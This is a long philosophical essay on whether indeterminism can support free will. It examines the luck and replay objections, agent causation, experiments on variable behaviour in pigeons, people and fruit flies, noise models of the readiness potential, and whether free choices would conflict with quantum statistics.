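In *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, Shabo argues that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would count as free. Suppose the decay of an atom in Ralph's brain tips him towards chocolate. Balaguer could say that the decay was an outside influence because it came before the choice. But then his case for Ralph's control depends heavily on whether a chance event happens just before the decision or as part of it. In a later paper, *Free will and mystery* (2013), Shabo asks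 libertarians to explain how an agent could settle which of two possible futures happens.

Pereboom objects that event-causal libertarians treat control as causing things, and a decision does not cause itself. Balaguer replies that there may be two kinds of control, only one of which requires the agent to cause the outcome. A libertarian needs only the other kind, provided it is worth wanting. This position is coherent, but it does not provide the causal control that some critics wanted.

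### Luck early in life

Mele suggests that libertarians can accept some luck at the moment of decision if agents have helped to set the odds. A four-year-old who resists grabbing his sister's toy may have had only an even chance of resisting. Nobody holds him as responsible as they would an adult, but Mele's argument requires only that he be slightly responsible. His action and its results change the odds the next time he is tempted. By adulthood, the odds reflect a long history of his own decisions.

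Here the outcome depends on the agent's reasons and his past. But if chance shaped his early decisions, it also helped to shape the character they formed. An urn model shows how large the effect of early chance can be. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. In the long run, about a tenth of such urns settle above 90% white and another tenth below 10%.

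A child, unlike an urn, can think about what he has done and try to change. Carstensen draws on this ability to argue for a conception of free will in which agents make decisions that alter their own motives, and accepts some randomness as part of freedom. Hans Briegel and Thomas Müller answer the replay argument with a model agent whose memory shapes its random steps. A critic will object that the child's first decision to change was partly luck if his character did not determine it, and that if his character did determine it, that character came partly from earlier luck. Mele can reply that the same is true of every skill and virtue, and that people still deserve some credit for what they make of a lucky start.

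### What an open future could add

Another version of the objection is that if determined agents lack the control that responsibility requires, making their decisions undetermined seems unlikely to supply it. Christopher Franklin answers that freedom requires both an ability and an opportunity to use it. A pianist locked out of the room with the piano keeps her ability to play but has no opportunity to use it. Unlocking the door gives her that opportunity without improving her playing. If incompatibilists are right, determinism similarly denies agents the opportunity to use an ability they already have.

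Pereboom once used this version, but Franklin persuaded him to give it up. Suppose that an agent, and not just events in her, causes her decisions, but that factors beyond her control determine which decisions she causes. Pereboom thinks she would not be responsible for them. If nothing determined which decisions she caused, she might be responsible, so removing determinism could make a difference.

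On Franklin's account, decisions depend on reasons through the abilities that compatibilists already describe, and indeterminism adds the opportunity to decide otherwise. The account therefore handles reasons about as well as compatibilism does, but it does not explain why the pianist, with the door unlocked, plays in one replay and walks away in another. Franklin also develops Velleman's proposal that a desire to act on the best reasons can play the agent's role in a decision. Pereboom points out that this desire favours neither option when the reasons are tied. If the businesswoman's reasons did favour stopping, the desire could help explain why she usually stopped, but not why she sometimes drove on.

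### The agent as cause

In reply to Pereboom's argument, agent-causal libertarians say that the businesswoman herself settles what she does by causing it. In Timothy O'Connor's version, her reasons shape how she tends to use her power to cause actions. Randolph Clarke has set out a version in which she and her reasons cause the decision together. Both versions allow reasons to make some decisions more probable than others.

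Pereboom agrees that such a power would answer the luck objection. The past is the same in both replays, but she causes herself to stop in only one, so the difference is her doing. He doubts that anyone has this power, because it would take a wild coincidence for that person's choices to match the probabilities given by physics.

Van Inwagen thinks the replay argument applies to agent causation too. In a later version, God replays a decision by a woman named Marie, who chooses one option in 30% of the runs and another in the rest. Even if she causes the decision in every run, it is hard to see why her causing this one is any less a matter of chance than an undetermined event would be.

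An agent-causal theorist can reply that van Inwagen is looking for something further that makes Marie use her power in one way, and that she would not be in control if such a thing existed. This reply restores the agent whom Pereboom found missing, but it does not make her choice depend any more on her reasons. Her reasons have already affected the odds, and what she adds varies between runs in which those reasons are the same. To that extent, the theory identifies Marie as the cause but does not answer Levy's question about explanation.

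In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward describes action as the exercise of a two-way power, a power to act or to refrain. Suppose that a woman has every reason to accept a job. Steward's view requires only that she might not have accepted it at that moment. Replays of her choice then look less arbitrary, because they can differ in when she accepts without including a senseless refusal. The businesswoman is a harder case because she will have driven past if she does not stop now. Stockdale (2024), in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility*, examines whether the two-way power solves the problem of luck.

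### Noise in deliberation

In the replay argument, chance seems to enter at the moment of decision. McCall and Lowe think this is a mistake, and that the whole process of deliberation is undetermined. Levy replies in *Bad luck once again* that the luck objection applies just as well to a process as to a single event, because reasons still don't explain the result.

In *Chance, Choice, and Control* (2025), also a chapter of Potter's thesis, Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell argue that one common form of the luck objection assumes a brain that is determined except for occasional random events. They reject this picture. If the brain's components are noisy all the time, no single accident takes over a person's behavior, as it would if a quantum event made someone leap up and eat a slug. Living things survive by keeping this noise within limits, which is a kind of control, although it doesn't guarantee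 any result.

Potter and Mitchell have a separate answer to the replay argument, which is that Jane's holiday decision has no fixed probability before she deliberates. Her brain cannot store odds for every situation she might meet, so she has to work out how much each reason matters as she thinks. In the models of decision-making that they cite, evidence for each option builds up noisily, the options inhibit one another, and the process ends when one reaches a threshold. By then Jane has given more weight to her reasons for Hawaii, and this weighting explains why she chose it.

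The point about storage does not show that the decision has no prior probability. A radium atom's decay has a probability, though the atom does not store it. If the laws give probabilities for the small events in Jane's brain, they may also give one for her decision, even if nobody could calculate it.

The weighting account is more promising because it makes the final choice depend on reasons as Jane has come to see them. But if God rewinds the universe to before she starts thinking, she will give more weight to Hawaii in some runs and to Colorado in others. In *Free Agency and Lemos's Indeterministic Weightings Model of Libertarian Free Will*, Campbell (2026) makes a similar objection to Lemos, whose work Potter and Mitchell draw on. Campbell finds the model too "luck-infected" to succeed without a deeper account of how agents control the weighting.

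Potter and Mitchell reply that an agent can control an action despite some noise. A sailor who reaches harbour through gusty winds has controlled the boat, although she could not have predicted every turn of the tiller. Jane, however, is still deciding what to do. If chance helps to determine what she decides, her skill in carrying out the decision does not show that she controlled the decision itself.

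*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a commentary published in October 2025, argues that Potter and Mitchell have not shown what indeterminism adds. On their own account, an organism gains control by constraining the noise, so the noise itself cannot make the organism's choices more its own. The commentary goes too far in assuming that controlling a choice means making it inevitable, since a nurse who follows her patients' charts imperfectly still has some control over what she gives them. But its main objection is good. Potter and Mitchell value an open future because it allows the organisation of a whole system to affect what its parts do. They illustrate this with a computer, whose hardware and software constrain the flow of its electrons. A computer's organisation would have that effect even if its parts were deterministic, and engineers work hard to make them behave as if they were.

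Compatibilists may also need to answer the luck objection. If people can act freely whether or not determinism is true, some of their free acts might be undetermined. McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists therefore cannot leave the luck problem to libertarians, and that responsiveness to reasons does not solve it. Suppose the nurse usually obeys allergy warnings but by chance gives a patient penicillin despite the warning on the chart. Her usual response to such warnings does not explain why she ignored this one, or show that she was in control when she did.

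## Experiments since 1985 on whether variable behaviour is noise

Potter and Mitchell argue that living things control their own noise. Psychologists have tested part of this idea by rewarding animals for behaving unpredictably. If variation in behaviour is only noise in the nervous system, rewarding it should have no effect. It might even reduce the variation, because a reward usually makes an animal repeat what it has just done.

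### Pigeons that earn food by varying

In 1985, Page and Neuringer rewarded pigeons for varying their pecks. *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2010) describes the procedure. In each trial a pigeon made eight pecks, each on a left or right key, so 256 sequences were possible. It got food only if its sequence differed from each of its last five, and otherwise got a short timeout. The birds produced highly varied sequences and earned food on most trials.

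The birds might have varied because they missed food whenever they repeated a sequence, rather than because varying was rewarded, since animals also vary more when food becomes scarce. Page and Neuringer therefore compared two conditions. In the first, a bird earned food only if its sequence differed from each of the previous 50. In the second, each bird got food on the same trials as before, whatever it pecked. The birds varied much less in the second condition and tended to keep pecking the same key. *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* (Neuringer and Jensen, 2012) also discusses this comparison.

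Barry Schwartz had reported in 1982 that pigeons could not learn to vary. His birds had to avoid repeating their last eight-peck sequence and peck each of two keys exactly four times, and they earned food on only 36% of trials. But only 70 of the 256 possible sequences have four pecks on each key, so a bird pecking at random would have earned food on about 27% of trials. When Page and Neuringer dropped the requirement of four pecks per key, their pigeons succeeded on more than 90% of trials.

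A bird that has to avoid only its last few sequences can succeed by memory. With five to avoid, cycling through six sequences earns food every time. Random pecking succeeds about 98% of the time, or (255/256)⁵, because it sometimes repeats a recent sequence by accident. With 50 to avoid, the bird would have to cycle through 51 sequences, while random pecking still succeeds about 82% of the time. Animals seem to use memory when the task is easy enough. Budgerigars that had to avoid their last song sang mainly two songs, and those that had to avoid their last two sang mainly three.

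Page and Neuringer tested whether pigeons relied on memory by varying the length of the peck sequences, each of which had to differ from the previous three. A bird using memory would have to keep track of 12 pecks with four-peck sequences and 24 with eight-peck ones, so it should do worse as sequences got longer. A bird pecking at random should do better, with its success rate rising from about 82% to 99%. The pigeons did better with longer sequences. Accidental slips could have produced the same result, so a later experiment kept the number of possible sequences at 64 by using six pecks on two keys, three on four keys or two on eight. The results again fitted random pecking.

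Neuringer also interfered with memory directly, by making rats pause for up to 20 seconds between lever presses. As the pauses grew, rats that had learned the fixed sequence left, left, right, right made more mistakes, while rats that earned food for varying their presses did better. Five rats trained on both tasks were bad at repeating the fixed sequence when drunk, but varied as successfully as when sober.

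Each press may therefore have been nearly independent of the presses before it, as with an uninformed chooser. But how much the animals varied depended on what they had learned. Page and Neuringer taught pigeons to repeat one sequence when the keys were blue and to vary when they were red, and the birds switched when the colours swapped roles. An observer could work out the colour of the keys from the pecks alone, even though each peck was hard to predict when the keys were red.

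It is less clear what the animals learn. A rule against repeating a sequence also tends to reward switching between keys. In one experiment, pigeons earned food for any sequence in which they switched keys once or twice, and they varied their sequences even though they could have repeated the same one every time. Rewarding switches probably does not explain all of the variation, since a later study found more variation when the reward depended on variation itself.

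### People who learn to look random

People who try to produce random digits usually fail statistical tests of randomness. In a 1986 experiment by Neuringer, high school and college students typed 6,000 digits as randomly as they could, using only 1 and 2, and they failed too. They then got feedback after every 100 digits, at first on one test and eventually on ten. After tens of thousands of digits, their sequences passed all ten. Neuringer himself later learned to pass as many as 30.

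As Neuringer and Jensen point out, the digits of π look random too, and students can even learn to be erratic by following a rule. Neuringer and Voss gave them feedback on how well they imitated this one:

next number = 4 × last number × (1 − last number)

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. The students came close to following it with practice, but did worse when they had to pause between responses, presumably because they needed to remember the last number. In another experiment, three students practised four separate rule-based sequences and four random-like ones. The rule-based sequences interfered with one another, while the random-like ones mostly became more random. Erratic behaviour can evidently come from using earlier responses as well as from ignoring them.

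Neuringer and Jensen also report experiments on when behaviour looks voluntary. Participants watched dots, controlled by computer programs, that moved in one of three directions. Each direction represented a gamble, and a dot changed colour when it won. One program matched its choices to its past wins, so if half had come from the first gamble, 30% from the second and 20% from the third, it chose the gambles with those probabilities. Others spread their choices more evenly (40%, 33% and 28% in one case) or favoured the best gamble more strongly.

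Participants rated the matching program as most like a person making voluntary choices. When told that some of the dots showed real people's choices, they also most often identified it as human. Programs that chose more evenly were harder to predict but got lower ratings. These results show how people judge whether behaviour is voluntary, but the judgements can be wrong, since the matching program consisted of a few lines of arithmetic and a source of random numbers.

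### Fruit flies with nothing to see

Animals can be unpredictable even without the training that the pigeons and students needed. Biologists joke about a "Harvard Law", under which an animal in a carefully controlled experiment "will behave as it damned well pleases". In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues tested whether this unpredictability is just noise.

Each fruit fly was glued to a small copper hook and held in the middle of a cylinder 58 millimetres wide. The fly could beat its wings but not turn, and a meter recorded its twisting force 20 times a second for 30 minutes. Short bursts of force correspond to the sharp turns that flies make in free flight. Thirteen flies saw only blank white walls. Of two other groups of 13, one saw a single stripe and the other saw an even pattern, and the flies in both groups could rotate the walls by trying to turn.

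Maye and colleagues compared the intervals between turns with several models of noise:

- **Turns at a constant average rate.** In this model turns are as memoryless as the decay of atoms. The flies had too many long intervals to fit it.
- **Turns at a randomly changing rate.** This model did produce many long intervals. But shuffling its intervals made no clear difference to a measure of their structure, whereas shuffling the flies' intervals did.
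- **A chain of random processes, each setting the rate of the next.** With a suitable link between the processes, the intervals were related over long stretches, but less strongly than those of the flies in the blank arena.

The researchers used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which the effect of a small change depends on the current state, gave better forecasts than linear ones. The improvement was slight for the intervals and larger for the raw record of force. A simulated fly with three nonlinear parts showed the same pattern only when those parts were unstable, but its turns then no longer resembled a real fly's. Maye and colleagues concluded that unstable circuits in the brain start the turns.

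This is good evidence against the simpler noise models. But *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* goes too far in excluding all "essentially stochastic models", because a nonlinear model could also give better forecasts of a nonlinear system that noise constantly disturbs. The results also don't show that more than one future was possible. Maye and colleagues accept that the underlying process may be deterministic, and they use "indeterministic" to describe behaviour that nobody can predict exactly.

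However, the timing of a fly's turns was related to the timing of its earlier turns even when the surroundings gave no visual cues, so the flies were not choosing without information. This relation need not involve memory in the everyday sense, because a fly that gradually tired over half an hour might also space its turns differently at the start and the end. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* applies other measures of complexity to the data and also finds little randomness in the flies' behaviour.

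### Freedom as a biological trait

Björn Brembs, who worked on the fly study, used such findings to redefine free will in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010). He rejects every metaphysical account and treats free will as something that brains evolved. An animal that competitors, prey and predators cannot predict has an advantage over them, and it may find food that an animal with fixed habits would miss. It can still use a proven response when that works best.

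The biologist Seymour Benzer, quoted in *Predictable or Not*, noticed that some flies run towards a light and others stay put. When he separated the two groups and tested them again, the same percentage of each group ran. *Predictable or Not* suggests that each fly may have some freedom to choose, since otherwise the runners would run again and the others would stay. But the result rules out only fixed preferences. It would also occur if each fly ran at random with the same fixed probability, or if the flies were deterministic and their internal states had changed between the tests.

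Retesting can at least separate lasting differences between flies from variation within each fly. Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021), in *Collective action or individual choice*, found that about 70% of flies in a maze walked into the bright arm, and concluded that both individuality and spontaneity contribute to the choice. If half the flies chose the light 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, 70% would choose it on the first test. On the second, about 76% of the flies that first chose the light would choose it, compared with about 57% of those that first chose the dark. If all the flies were alike, both figures would be 70%.

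Incompatibilists can object that Brembs's account does not address the kind of freedom they mean, because an unstable deterministic brain would offer all the same advantages. Compatibilists may also find the account insufficient. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, and a fly that dodges unpredictably does not. Brembs could answer that human freedom developed from simpler abilities that flies share. That seems plausible, but it would make unpredictability at most one part of free will.

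Suppes (1994), in *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will*, also requires a goal. He calls a movement voluntary if nobody can predict it from the laws of physics and the starting conditions, but someone who knows the goal can. Nobody could calculate a shopper's exact path to the grocery store, because she constantly corrects it in response to what she sees. Yet someone who knows that she wants milk and bread can predict, to within a metre, that she will end up at the door. Suppes admits that even a thermostat moves voluntarily in a weak sense, so this definition is also easy to meet.

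Suppes also argues that we cannot tell from data on movement whether a system is indeterministic or deterministic but unstable. The experiments with pigeons, students and flies have the same limit, because they test whether behaviour depends on its history and its consequences, and either kind of system could produce that dependence.

### Noise that builds up to a movement

Some researchers have used noise to explain when people move. In a typical experiment, volunteers press a button whenever they feel like it while electrodes record the voltage at the scalp. On average, this voltage starts to drift about a second before the press. The American physiologist Benjamin Libet reported in 1983 that this drift, the readiness potential, begins before people are aware of deciding to move. Many readers concluded that the brain makes the decision before the person is aware of it.

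Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene offered a different explanation in 2012. In their model, a level of activity x changes a little at each moment:

change in x = (I − kx) × time step + random noise

Here I is a weak, constant push towards moving, and kx is a leak that grows with the activity. If I is 0.11 and k is 0.5, for example, the activity would settle at 0.22 without noise. If the threshold for moving is 0.3, the person moves only when random fluctuations carry the activity over it. Averaging many such records, aligned at the moment of movement, produces a slow rise because every record ends at the threshold, so the rise need not mean that the brain decided early.

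To test the model, Schurger and colleagues sometimes interrupted the volunteers with a click and asked them to press as fast as possible when they heard it. If activity fluctuates all the time, some clicks should come when it happens to be near the threshold, and people should respond quickly to those clicks. The fastest responses did follow a drift in voltage that had begun before the click.

Later results are mixed. In 2014, Masayoshi Murakami and colleagues studied rats that could wait for a larger reward or give up. Some neurons became steadily more active until the rat gave up, and their activity rose faster when it gave up sooner, as in a model where activity builds up to a threshold. But in 2020, Eoin Travers and colleagues searched brain recordings from people for similar drifts at times when nobody was about to move. They found many, but these were just as common when the task allowed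 no voluntary movement, so they judged them to be false matches. If that is right, it counts against the idea that the readiness potential is just ordinary fluctuation that happened to reach a threshold.

The model may also apply only to choices that don't matter. Uri Maoz and colleagues reported in 2019 that the readiness potential appeared when people chose arbitrarily between two charities that would benefit equally, but was absent when their choice decided which charity might receive $1,000.

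Even where the model fits, the noise explains only when the volunteer presses, not why she presses, which is that she agreed to take part. The source of the noise remains unclear, and the model does not require it to be undetermined. The model fits the recordings just as well when it is run on an ordinary computer with pseudo-random numbers.

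## Whether free choices would upset the statistics of physics

Suppose some of the noise in a person's brain is quantum noise, and her will settles how it turns out. Schrödinger used his example of the smoker to object that physics has already fixed the odds. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave this statistics objection its best-known form in *Causality and Determination*, her 1971 inaugural lecture at Cambridge. Anscombe was an incompatibilist and stated the objection so that she could answer it, but she thought it more serious than the objection from luck.

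### Laws about frequencies

Anscombe compared the laws of nature to the rules of chess, which seldom force a player to make a particular move. But quantum laws also cover how often things happen. In chess, White can begin in 20 ways, and about 44% of games begin with the king's pawn moving two squares. Every player could give up that opening without breaking a rule. If an extra rule required 44% of all games to begin that way, the players could break it together, even though no single game could.

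The Born rule resembles that extra rule. Suppose someone's choice between tea and coffee each morning depended on the outcome of the same quantum measurement, with a probability of one half for each drink. No single cup of tea would conflict with the rule, but if she gave up coffee for good, her choices would depart from those odds, just as those of Schrödinger's smoker would if the smoker quit.

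Derk Pereboom has used a similar argument against agent causation since 1995:

1. Our best physical theories give the physical part of every act a probability, which depends on the laws and the earlier state of the world.
2. Take a large class of possible acts whose physical parts each have a probability of 0.32. Almost certainly, close to 32% of them will happen.
3. If agents settle which of these acts happen, they must freely choose close to 32% of them.
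4. But an agent who is a cause in her own right could go against her inclinations every time.
5. So nothing explains why the choices match the probability, and the match would be a "wild coincidence".

The match would have to be close. Out of 10,000 such possible acts, there should be a 95% chance that between about 3,110 and 3,290 happen. An agent-causal theorist could say instead that free choices depart from the predicted frequencies, but Pereboom replies that nobody has found such departures.

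Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, raises the same problem for Kevin Mitchell, who thinks that undetermined physics leaves organisms room to decide. Suppose Goff is about to decide whether to water a plant, and the Born rule gives a 90% chance that his particles will end up where they would be if he watered it. If someone made a million exact copies of him, about 900,000 would water the plant, give or take a few hundred, and the same would be true of another million copies. Goff thinks that if the choice were really up to each copy, the number who water the plant should vary unpredictably from one million to the next.

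That last step isn't justified. The copies share the same memories, wishes and information, and none of them knows what the others are doing. If each is equally inclined to water the plant, the total will be steady even if every choice is free. It is harder to explain why the inclination should be exactly 90%, which someone could in principle calculate from the particles without mentioning a chooser.

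### Letting the frequencies change

Goff's own solution is that the laws of physics hold only when no other causes are at work. On this view, the Born rule gives a 90% chance that Goff will water the plant if nothing else affects the particles. A power of choice in Goff's brain could change the result without breaking the law, just as a gust of wind can carry off a falling leaf without breaking the law of gravity.

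The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, whose view of laws Goff adopts, discusses a banknote blown about a city square. No physicist can calculate where it will land. Most would say that the wind is made of molecules and exerts ordinary forces, and that only the difficulty of the calculation prevents a prediction. Cartwright replies that this claim goes beyond the evidence, because physicists have tested their laws mainly where they can identify all the forces. She is right about the evidence, but the wind is a weak precedent for a power of choice, because physicists know a good deal about how moving air pushes things, while nobody has measured a force exerted by a will.

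Others propose outright that the will changes the frequencies. Nayakar and Srikanth expected free will to appear as departures from the Born rule. In *Libertarian free will and quantum indeterminism*, Mandayam Nayakar, Omkar and Srikanth (2012) develop a model in which free will overrides physical causes. They accept that departures from the Born rule would in principle conflict with known conservation laws, and that the brain might therefore not obey standard physics. They also expect the departures to be hard to distinguish from quantum and neural noise.

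A will's influence on quantum events could be very hard to detect. Suppose that a quantum event with two equally likely results goes the way the will wants 51% of the time. An observer who knew what the will wanted each time would gain an average of about 0.0003 bits of evidence per event. She would need roughly 35,000 events, on average, for the evidence to favor an influence by 1,000 to 1. An observer who didn't know what the will wanted might never notice the influence.

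*How Free Will Could Will* (2012) lets the will choose which measurement takes place. The Born rule covers the results of a measurement, not this choice, and the paper keeps the rule unchanged, citing an argument that it follows from the ban on sending signals faster than light. The choice could matter because turning a polarising beam splitter by 45 degrees, for example, can change a photon's exit path from a certainty to an even chance.

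In a laboratory, though, a hand or a motor turns the splitter. If a physical process in the brain does the equivalent, the laws of physics presumably give that process a probability too, so the statistics objection applies to it. Otherwise, the will is interfering with the brain after all.

Pereboom's reply that nobody has found any departures from quantum probabilities is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has been able to look for them properly. No one can calculate from quantum mechanics the probability that a person will water a plant, so no experiment has compared that probability with what people do. Physicists accepted relativity for years before they had tested all its predictions, but relativity had other successes to support it, and the proposal that wills alter quantum frequencies has none yet.

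### One act in many physical forms

Anscombe replied that the objection implausibly assumes that the same tiny physical events lie behind the same action every time. Someone who drinks tea every morning might drink it at 7:15 or 7:30, from one cup or another, after hesitating or without a thought. Her brain and body are never in quite the same state on two mornings. So there may be no single kind of quantum event that must have the same outcome every time she has tea.

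This answers the simple version of the objection, in which one kind of event always leads to tea, but not a version in which the events vary. Suppose a die roll in her brain settles each morning's drink. On odd days 1, 2 and 3 lead to tea, and on even days 4, 5 and 6 do. If she has tea for 30 days, each number may still come up five times, and someone who counted only the numbers would find nothing wrong. But the chance of tea was one half each morning, so the probability of 30 teas in a row is less than one in a billion. Someone who knew which numbers led to tea on each day could see that the rolls were not behaving like those of a fair die.

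Anscombe supported her reply with an analogy. Suppose that a constantly shaken glass box contains millions of tiny coloured particles. Statistical laws describe how the particles move and how often small patches of one colour form. Yet the word "Coca-Cola" is always legible on one side of the box, though its letters vary in size, shape, colour and position. Anscombe thought it far from clear that whatever produces the word would have to violate the statistical laws.

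In 2022 the philosopher Thomas Müller tested this by writing a computer program that simulates such a box. It has 50 × 50 × 50 cells, each holding a particle of one of two colours. At each of 10 million steps, the program picks two neighbouring cells at random and swaps their particles with a probability of about 75%. Müller compared three versions:

| Cause at work | Number of swaps | Share of steps |
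|---|---|---|
| None | 7,524,081 | 75.2% |
| Sorting the colours | 6,506,518 | 65.1% |
| Making patterns | 7,522,410 | 75.2% |

The sorting cause moves one colour towards one side of the box. Once the colours have separated, it blocks many swaps at the boundary between them, so the total number of swaps falls well below normal. If a will worked like this, it would visibly affect the basic statistics.

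The third cause draws peace signs, 21 cells wide, on the sides of the box. Where chance has already produced something a little like a peace sign, it allows swaps that improve the picture and blocks almost all others. When a picture is good enough, the cause leaves it to the shaking and starts another elsewhere. In the reported run it completed eight. Müller roughly estimates the probability of finding even one in a randomly filled box at one in 10⁶⁰. Yet the total number of swaps was only 1,671 lower than with no cause at work, a difference that could easily occur between two undisturbed runs. The distribution of swaps among the cells also looked the same.

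Müller concedes that something must have changed at the level of the particles, since the box contains nothing else. The motions of some particles are now newly correlated. He argues that this need not count as breaking the statistical laws, because people infer the correlations only from the picture, not from studying the particles' motion. He adds that a real box, like a real person, constantly interacts with its surroundings, where such correlations soon become impossible to trace.

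An anonymous referee suggested a simpler case, a string of binary digits that coin tosses keep changing. A cause could make patterns in the string while leaving each digit equally likely to be 0 or 1. With two digits, it could produce only 00 and 11, each half the time. Each digit alone would look like a fair coin toss, but two fair coins would also give 01 and 10. Müller agrees that the cause has altered the basic process here, but thinks his box is different because its correlations are harder to state in terms of the particles.

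Müller's program shows that a cause can produce large, recognisable effects while leaving the overall frequencies intact, but its details count against him. The rule for swaps applied to every pair of cells, and the cause broke it at the places where it was drawing the sign. Someone who had a picture of the sign and a list of those places could detect this by watching the particles. At those places, a swap that improves the picture always happens, and any other swap happens only about 1% of the time. Under the original rule, each kind would happen about 75% of the time. Each blocked swap therefore multiplies the odds that the cause is interfering by about four, and ten in a row multiply them by about a million.

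### Rearranging the order

The marginal frequencies in Müller's box stay the same because the cause's effects are spread out. A cause could also preserve these frequencies by changing only the order of events. *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will* (2014) describes an earlier proposal of this kind, and Masi (2024) illustrates the idea with a simulation in *Quantum Indeterminacy and Libertarian Panpsychism*.

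When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms bright and dark bands on a screen. Quantum mechanics gives the probability that a photon will land in each band, but not where any particular photon will land. Masi simulated 20,000 photons and let each one move a dot according to where it landed. The dot had a 24% chance of moving left, 24% of moving right, 17% of moving up and 17% of moving down, and otherwise stayed where it was. It started at (0, 0) and wandered without hitting a target at (50, 50).

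Masi then shuffled the order in which the photons arrived, without changing how many landed in each place. The dot took a different path each time but always finished at the same point, because the same moves add up to the same total in any order. After trying a fairly small number of orders, Masi found one that took the dot through the target at step 10,091. Masi concludes that an agent who controlled the order could steer the dot without breaking any probabilistic law, since these laws concern only the frequencies.

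That conclusion follows only if we leave out half of the law, which is that the photons' results are statistically independent. When photons are sent one at a time in the same way, quantum mechanics gives each one the same probabilities, whatever the earlier photons did and wherever anybody has put a target. Shuffling the results at random keeps this independence, but picking their order because it reaches the target does not.

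A fair test would be to announce the targets beforehand. This matters because every path passes through many points, and anyone could claim afterwards that the agent had been aiming for one of them. Suppose that a randomly ordered run reaches a given target with probability q. The probability of reaching m announced targets in m separate runs is then

qᵐ

If q is 0.01, the probability of three successes in a row is one in a million. An observer who knew the targets would then have strong evidence that something was steering the dot, even if the bands on the screen looked exactly as predicted.

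Masi partly recognises this problem in a footnote. A regular sequence such as 101010… can still count as random, Masi says, if it does not turn up more often than chance would allow. Applied to the dot, this condition would limit an agent to one success in a hundred when q is 0.01. She would not be steering, because she would hit her targets only as often as she would by chance.

The unchanged totals would also be suspicious if every run had them. In 20,000 photons, the expected number of moves to the left is 4,800, but the actual number should usually vary by about 60 from run to run. The probability of exactly 4,800 is only about one in 150, and the probability of getting it in two further runs is about one in 23,000. An agent could let the totals vary as chance requires, but, acting in time, she would still lack the complete list of 20,000 results that Masi's program had before it looked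 for a good order. If she used 200 extra moves to the right on her way to the target, later photons would have to make up for them, but real photons do not compensate for earlier ones.

Masi also quotes Randolph Clarke's observation in *Are we free to obey the laws?* (2010) that probabilistic laws do not require a precise distribution in any finite number of trials. This is true, and Pereboom accepts it. If the probability of an act is 0.32 on each of 100 occasions, an agent could refrain every time without contradicting the law. But the chance of this is about two in 10¹⁷, so anyone who saw it happen would conclude that the probability had not been 0.32. *Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will* calls this restriction "long-run determinism". That is an exaggeration, since a great many sequences remain open, but an agent who wanted one of the improbable ones would almost never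 get it.

The physicist Ruth Kastner argued in 2016 that one cannot model a complex creature's choice as a single measurement on a single quantum state. According to Masi, she concludes that the Born rule cannot serve as a test for free will. Her argument explains why nobody can carry out the test in practice, but a choice that involves billions of quantum events still has a probability if those events do. The objection would fail only if quantum mechanics gave no probabilities for whole creatures, and Kastner's reply would then resemble Goff's.

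### Odds that change with what people do

Pereboom's example seems to involve an agent who repeatedly faces the same odds. Runyan objects in *Agent-causal libertarianism, statistical neural laws and wild coincidences* that there is no evidence this ever happens. People's actions change their motives and brains, and so change the probability of what they do next.

Runyan's example is Ellie, a student who can raise her hand to answer a question. At the start of the course, the probability that she will do so is 0.32 on each of 100 occasions. Any total from 25 to 39 raised hands would fit that probability by an ordinary statistical test. But suppose she raises her hand the first time and enjoys it. The probability rises to 0.65 for the second question, and then to 0.7, 0.75 and 0.87 for the next three. The probability that she raises her hand all five times is then nearly one in ten, compared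 with about one in 300 if it had stayed at 0.32 for each question.

Runyan cites experiments in which people repeatedly chose which hand to move, and each choice affected the probability of making the same choice again. Neurons that are active together also tend to strengthen their connections. So Runyan has good grounds for thinking that choices change the odds of later choices, and these odds must change if Schrödinger's smoker is to quit without defying any physical law.

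But the objection applies even if the odds change. A weather forecaster may give a different chance of rain every day, and people can still check her forecasts by collecting all the days on which she said 30% and seeing whether it rained on about 30% of them. Similarly, one could in principle collect all the occasions, for Ellie and everyone else, on which the laws gave an act a probability of 0.65. If the laws are right, the act happened on about 65% of those occasions. Pereboom's class of acts with a probability of 0.32 can likewise include acts by different people at different times.

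Runyan's reply therefore explains how Ellie's past choices shape her later odds, but not why each choice should fit the odds at the time if she makes it independently of them. Raising her hand the first time changed the probability that she would raise it again, but the probability of that first raise was still 0.32.

### Agents already in the laws

The coincidence disappears if the agent's choices are not independent of the odds. Baker (2017), in *Rejecting Pereboom's empirical objection to agent-causation*, defends a view of this kind, which builds on Clarke's theory that an agent and her reasons cause a decision together. On this view, it is a law of nature that neither produces the decision alone. The probability of 0.32 is then the probability that the agent, with those reasons, will cause the act, so the match between agents' choices and the laws needs no separate explanation.

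This removes the coincidence, but it also means that the statistics cannot show whether the agent caused the decision, since the frequencies would be the same if brain events caused it without her. A critic can also say that the physical explanation is simpler, because the same laws apply to particles in stones, where no agent is involved. Baker accepts that we cannot decide between the two explanations on evidence alone. A defender of agent causation therefore needs another reason to believe in it, such as the thought that nobody could be responsible without it.

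*The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) similarly holds that an agent's actions can be free from her own point of view, within the limits of the Born rule, and still look like quantum randomness to an observer. At almost any moment she could respond in a huge number of ways, none of which an observer could tell from chance. That may leave her plenty of options, but if even someone who knows all her reasons cannot tell her choice from chance, then the choice follows her reasons no more closely than chance does.

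Christopher Taggart grants that agents settle their acts independently of the laws and could produce frequencies other than those the laws predict, but he denies that Pereboom has shown that a match is improbable. Pereboom can call a match a wild coincidence only if he has some idea how probable it was, before anyone looked at the evidence, that such agents would exist and would match the laws. Taggart sees no basis for assigning that probability. He points out that a probability measure can leave some sets without a value, and thinks this possibility may be one of them.

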